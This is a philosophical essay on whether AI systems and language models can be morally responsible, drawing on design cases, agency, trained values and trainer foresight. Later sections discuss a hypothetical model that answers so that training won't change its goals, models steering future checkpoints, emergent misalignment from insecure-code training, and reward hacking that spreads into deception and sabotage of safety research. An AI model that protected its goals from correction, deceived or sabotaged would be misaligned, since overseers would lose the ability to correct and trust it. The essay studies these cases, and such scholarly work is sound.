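In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä argue that robots would not be responsible even if they had every capacity that responsibility might require, including consciousness and the ability to reflect on their values. In their view, the way robots come to have these capacities and values rules out responsibility. Granting the capacities avoids the usual exchange, in which philosophers deny that robots can be responsible on the grounds that robots lack some capacity, such as emotion, and engineers reply that they will build it into the next robot.

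Their argument relies on Mele's idea of values that a person can't shed. Mele counts a value or preference as compelled if its owner can't get rid of it and didn't arrange for this himself. Mele also imagined a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable attitudes. The devil doesn't bypass the agent's capacities, since the agent had none before being created, but Mele thought we could reasonably regard those attitudes as compelled too.

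Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot's first goal guides everything it learns. A robot may learn things its designers never predicted, but without an initial goal, such as maximising a reward function, it would have no motivation even to learn. They contrast robots with a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he grows uneasy, gives up nearly all those values and becomes a peace activist.

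People also have drives, such as hunger, that they never chose and can't shed. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that outside causes may determine human characters, but reply that the kind of cause matters. In a 2019 restatement, which *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* quotes, they say that robots' goals and values are "necessarily manipulated". Yet they also say that compulsion doesn't have to come from an agent, so it is hard to see why evolution doesn't compel people in the same way. They could answer that people, unlike robots, can shed enough of their other values. But the soldier's son presumably gave up his values because of something he had never chosen, such as a dislike of seeing people suffer.

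The point about reward functions also applies poorly to language models. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the weights. The finished model can run without the reward, and it may or may not have learned to pursue reward as a goal. A model may still be unable to shed its trained dispositions, since models can't ordinarily retrain themselves. But this has to be shown for each disposition, and it doesn't follow from how reinforcement learning works.

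Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing machines with companies. People hold companies responsible although companies aren't conscious, and machines can also rank options, pursue goals and take account of harm. But designers determine the beliefs and desires from which a machine chooses, and Courtenage thinks this puts it in the position of a person under covert manipulation. Having restricted options need not excuse someone. If a schemer leaves you no options except ways of harming your neighbour, you may still harm him because you want to. You have an excuse if the schemer has made you incapable of wanting anything else, and Courtenage thinks a machine's design restricts its desires in this way.

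On this account, the excuse doesn't apply to companies, because their members have wills of their own and can rewrite the company's policies. A machine that rewrites its own code still follows standards that come from its original design. Building in randomness doesn't change this, because the designers decided that the machine would follow the random result.

The point about standards would count against human responsibility too, since people also examine themselves by standards they already have. Levy used this to argue that thoroughly bad people can't be expected to reform, but few philosophers would extend it to everyone. Courtenage also concedes that a design might be weak enough to leave room for responsibility, for example if a robot's only instruction were to make people happy and it had to learn how from the happy people it met. He doesn't say how weak the design must be. Language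 models would be hard to classify, because nobody selected most of the opinions in the text they learn from, but developers choose quite carefully what to reward afterwards.

### What each answer to design cases asks of a designer

In the thesis *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) replies to Hakli and Mäkelä that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility. Philosophers have answered design cases in several ways, many of which the thesis explains in detail. Gudmunsen argues that all of these answers allow for responsible designed agents, though some make such agents much harder to build.

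Frankfurt and Watson give the hard-line reply that Ernie is responsible. Frankfurt saw "no paradox" in the idea that a manipulator might create a morally free agent. On their views, a designer only has to get the agent's present condition right, for instance by making sure its values govern what it does. Someone who agrees with Wolf would add that the agent must be able to tell right from wrong. It wouldn't matter how the designer achieved this.

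Fischer holds a historical view of responsibility, but he thinks Ernie can be responsible, as can Plum in Pereboom's second case. On his account, a designed agent can be responsible only if its designer does not later override its values. Fischer and Ravizza's conditions for ownership also require the agent to see itself as a fair target of resentment and gratitude, and to base this view on its evidence. A developer could easily train a language model to describe itself as responsible, but to meet this condition the model would have to reach that view by learning what its acts do and how people respond to them.

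Robyn Repko Waller gives a soft-line reply, on which Ernie deserves less blame because another agent intended that very act and brought it about by intervening. Developers who want a helpful model don't usually intend any particular reply to any particular user, so Waller's condition would seldom excuse the model.

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias defend a more demanding reply. They define an act's causal source as the earlier factor with the strongest and most stable connection to the act. When you go home, the causal source is normally your decision, because in a wide range of circumstances you would have gone if you had decided to and stayed if you hadn't. The causal source of a manipulated person's act is the manipulator's intention. Gudmunsen's thesis adapts this idea. It holds that an agent isn't responsible for an act if the causal source is something another agent did, whether or not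 that other agent intended the result, but that things like potholes, storms and evolution don't excuse anyone.

On this version, good intentions aren't enough, because even designers who want their system to think for itself decide what it can sense, do and care about. Choosing its desires at random from a list wouldn't help much, since the designers would have written the list. According to the thesis, completely random desires probably wouldn't produce a coherent agent. The thesis recommends letting artificial agents evolve instead, and concludes that no existing system meets the condition, including those produced by ordinary machine learning.

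Many people will reject some of the results accepted in the thesis. Beth would have no excuse if an electrical field had changed her values, and neither would Natalie, whose values changed in a storm. Fischer asks why it should matter to Ernie's responsibility if Diana made him by accident. The condition also affects Cole's case, since, according to the thesis, people whose parents indoctrinated them from birth probably aren't responsible for many of their acts. A boy who became just as hard through a run of misfortunes would not have that excuse.

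The condition also may not excuse language models as broadly as the thesis implies. Developers strongly influence a model's general manner, but a particular reply also depends on what the user wrote and on how the model processed it. To apply the condition, someone would have to compare the strength of these influences for each act.

### Whether a language model is an agent at all

Kane would also require that some of the agent's choices be undetermined. Language models seem to meet a version of this requirement. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one, so the same question can get different answers. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that such randomness doesn't amount to choice, and that current models aren't the kind of agents that responsibility requires. If this is right, their design makes no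 difference to whether they are responsible.

Keshet holds that responsible agents have commitments they can answer for. To have a commitment, an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself and be able to regard its acts as its own. Someone who thinks there is a dog in a yard has made a mistake if there isn't one, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has only malfunctioned, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it.

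Keshet compares language models to a thermometer, because they learn statistical relations among tokens and their output has only the meaning that readers give it. A model may state in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. Some models write out steps of reasoning before they answer, but Keshet regards these steps as more text from the same process. He argues that models don't recognise reasons as reasons, so even compatibilists should deny that models are responsible.

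One reply is that describing the mechanism doesn't settle whether a system responds to reasons, since we could also describe a person's neurons without mentioning reasons. To find out, we have to vary the reasons and see what the system does. By Fischer and Ravizza's standard, its responses should form an understandable pattern, so if one consideration is enough to make it refuse a request, a stronger one should be too. Researchers can test a model for this. A model that reversed its position on promises for no reason would do badly, but that would be a finding about that model, not about every system that predicts tokens. Keshet also says that sampling plays no part in training, but reinforcement learning trains a model using answers it has sampled.

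This reply works well against the claim that prediction rules out responding to reasons, but less well against the claim that nothing means anything to the model. Keshet could accept every result of such tests and still deny that the model is committed to anything. The distinction between attributability and accountability helps to show what remains in dispute. If a model regularly belittled users who wrote poor English, we could describe its manner as contemptuous and count that as a fault in the model. Resenting the model would make sense only if there were some attitude behind the manner, and philosophers disagree about what would show that such an attitude exists.

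Gudmunsen's thesis raises a different doubt with an imagined "Moral Decision Machine", which has a vast database of situations that people have faced. To negotiate with a hostage-taker, for example, it finds the closest match and does what the human negotiator did, searching again whenever the situation changes. Gudmunsen argues that the machine responds adequately to moral reasons, because the people it copies did. But it isn't a moral agent, on this view, because it always defers to someone else's moral judgement and so never acts on its own.

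Language models also learn morality from what people have written, so the same objection may apply to them, depending on how they use what they learned. A model that could only repeat the most common opinion in its training text would be deferring. If a model could follow an argument to a conclusion few people hold, it would be doing more than deferring, and it would be harder to distinguish from a student who learned ethics from books.

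### Values that come from training

Some developers have taken a position on whether trained values can be a model's own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published what it calls a constitution, which describes the character it wants Claude to have and which it uses in training. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic hopes that Claude's training will be compatible with Claude's choices being its own, and observes that everyone's character comes from somewhere. At the least, it hopes Claude can have the kind of freedom that consists in acting on coherent and rational attitudes that Claude endorses.

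This is close to what Frankfurt and Watson say about people. The remark that every character comes from somewhere resembles McKenna's reply about Beth and has the same weakness, since it could equally suggest that nobody's values are their own.

Anthropic acknowledges that training on the constitution shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so the company doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that it got the document right. Philosophers who hold a historical view would go further. The dean's brainwashers gave Beth both her new values and the standards by which she approves of them, so her approval doesn't show that the values are hers. Frankfurt would accept wholehearted approval wherever it came from, but even on his view we would need evidence that a model approves wholeheartedly. A statement that developers trained it to make isn't good evidence of that. Its behavior in situations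 its training didn't cover would be better evidence.

### Taking part in one's own training

Aristotle thought people partly form their own characters through their actions. Reinforcement learning is similar, since the algorithm strengthens or weakens tendencies that show up in what the model does. Elliott's point about children also applies, because developers shape the model by getting it to do things. But Aristotle held people responsible for their characters only if they knew that what they did repeatedly would shape them. A model that generates answers with no information about being in training is in much the same position as Cole was at six.

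The LessWrong forum post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* mentions evidence that models sometimes adjust their behaviour according to how it will affect future checkpoints, which are versions of a model that developers save during training. In some cases the models describe these checkpoints as future versions of themselves.

Suppose a model in training writes, without being asked to, that a certain answer will keep the algorithm from changing the model's goals, and then gives that answer. It may believe its developers want it to have those goals, but the same reasoning could lead it to protect bad goals.

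Such an episode would count as a choice that formed the model's character only if the reasoning affected what the model did. Models can write out reasoning that doesn't produce the answer that follows it, so researchers would need to alter or remove the reasoning and see whether the answer changed. The act must also have affected the later disposition. A single answer in a long training run may change almost nothing, like one more apology from Ames, but a regular pattern of such answers would matter more.

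The model would also need to understand what it was strengthening, and that understanding would have to guide what it did. The LessWrong post distinguishes between whether a model can explain what would happen and whether this information constrains it when it acts. The post suggests that in some recent incidents models could explain what would happen, but the information failed to constrain them. The customs officers are similar, since any of them could probably explain that people dislike public humiliation. The model would also need enough moral competence to recognise a reason against preserving the disposition, if there was one.

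The model in this example is trying to keep a disposition rather than acquire one. That could still make the model partly responsible for it, since Aristotle said that people must confirm their habits as adults. Strawson would object that the model chose to keep its goals because of goals that earlier training had given it. Fischer's answer about people could also apply here, since a model, like Ames, might preserve or weaken some of its dispositions by using others it didn't choose.

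If a model really did this, it would lose part of its excuse. Hakli and Mäkelä excuse robots because others gave them goals they can't shed. If a model knew it could let training remove a bad goal but acted to keep the goal, it would be more like Ames than Cole. On Khoury's theory, the later checkpoint might also inherit the blame, because it would still have the attitudes that produced the earlier act.

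### What trainers could foresee

Even if an AI model is never responsible for anything, the people who train it may be. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that AI systems can't be responsible because they depend on goals and values that people build into them. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* concludes that responsibility attaches to "those who delegate and design". Assigning responsibility this way is straightforward when a system does what its designers intended. Porter (2021) addresses the harder case, in which autonomous systems cause harms that nobody foresaw.

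Trainers have a good deal of control during training, since they choose the data, decide what to reward and can stop at any point, but they often have less foresight. Fischer illustrates the difference in a reply to Mele, which *Mele's Digital Zygote* applies to the developers of neural networks. Suppose an ordinary couple, John and Mary, conceive Ernie with the intention that he will do a certain thing in thirty years' time, and he does it. Fischer thinks they are not responsible for his act, and he infers that Diana isn't either. *Mele's Digital Zygote* rejects the inference, because Diana could foresee the act and John and Mary couldn't. It adds that some sanction might still be justified for the couple, because they would probably make Ernie do it if they learned how.

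A developer's share of responsibility seems to depend on how far developers can predict what their training will do. A good test case is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training produces broad bad dispositions. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 in *Emergent Misalignment*. They took OpenAI's GPT-4o and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with insecure code, without telling the user. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. But when researchers asked it about unrelated matters, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis or gave dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time.

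The flawed code alone didn't produce this effect. When the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same code didn't make the model broadly malicious. Boyd's training may have worked similarly. His instructors could have wanted only faster searches, but they mocked anyone who apologised, and recruits learned something more general about how to treat people.

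Before publishing, the team asked other researchers how surprising they would find various possible results, and they found the real ones very surprising. So developers who trained a model on insecure code in 2024 could have foreseen that it would write insecure code, but probably not that it would praise Nazis. Developers can foresee that almost any model will behave badly in some way, however they train it, so that prediction is too general to make them responsible for what this training did.

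Since 2025, developers have had fewer excuses. Later that year, researchers at Anthropic found a similar effect in reinforcement learning. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more deceptive and sometimes tried to sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented much of this spread. A developer who now rewards a model for cheating can foresee that it may become dishonest in other ways, and roughly how serious that would be, even if not which ways. Timpe's point about gravity also applies, because a small risk deserves much more attention when millions of people will use the model.

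Developers can also test what they have made before anyone relies on it, an opportunity Jeff lacked at fifteen. If nobody could have foreseen that a certain kind of training would make a model malicious, its developers may be blameless for training it that way, but they can still be to blame for releasing it without checking.

It is less clear how far ahead developers should look. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers aim for in today's models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. Developers tend to present their guidelines as provisional, and Anthropic says its constitution is likely to change in important ways. If Forethought is right, developers can't assume that revising such a document will undo a mistake in it.

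Emergent misalignment also complicates the claim that models are design cases. Betley's team started with a finished assistant with settled dispositions, and brief further training changed them radically. This resembles what happened to Sally. If GPT-4o had been an agent, someone who excused Sally would have reason to excuse the malicious version too. Mickey, the boy who woke up with a rascal's values, is an even closer match, because GPT-4o wasn't responsible for its old dispositions either.

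### Whether blame for the trainer reduces blame for the model

The people who train a model, those who adapt it and those who use it may share the blame for what it does. *Moral responsibility for computationally designed products* (Douglas et al., 2021) discusses a similar division in engineering, where designers use software that generates product designs. It holds both the designers and the software's developers responsible for flaws in the products. Likewise, a company that buys a model and trains it further on insecure code can't pass all the blame to the company that built it.

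If models aren't agents, they bear no blame that could reduce anyone else's. If some are, whether their blame reduces their trainers' depends on the theory of responsibility. On a present-state view, the model's responsibility depends on what it is like when it acts, and the trainers' depends on what they did and could foresee. Neither limits the other, just as two people who push a car off a cliff can each deserve full blame. A compatibilist could say the same about Diana and Ernie in Mele's zygote argument.

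On the view in Gudmunsen's thesis, a model isn't responsible for what it does if its trainers' acts are the causal source of it. Deery and Nahmias think two causes are rarely equally strong, but when they are, the agents share responsibility. Finding that the model was the causal source of its own act wouldn't clear trainers who could have foreseen and prevented it.

A developer therefore can't escape blame just by arguing that its model is a responsible agent, any more than Cole's parents could by pointing out that Cole is now an adult. In one respect developers have less of an excuse than the parents, because a company that runs its own model can usually retrain or withdraw it, while Cole's parents can no longer do much about his character. Each report that the model has treated someone badly also makes the next incident easier to foresee, so a developer that was blameless for the first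 may be to blame for the second.
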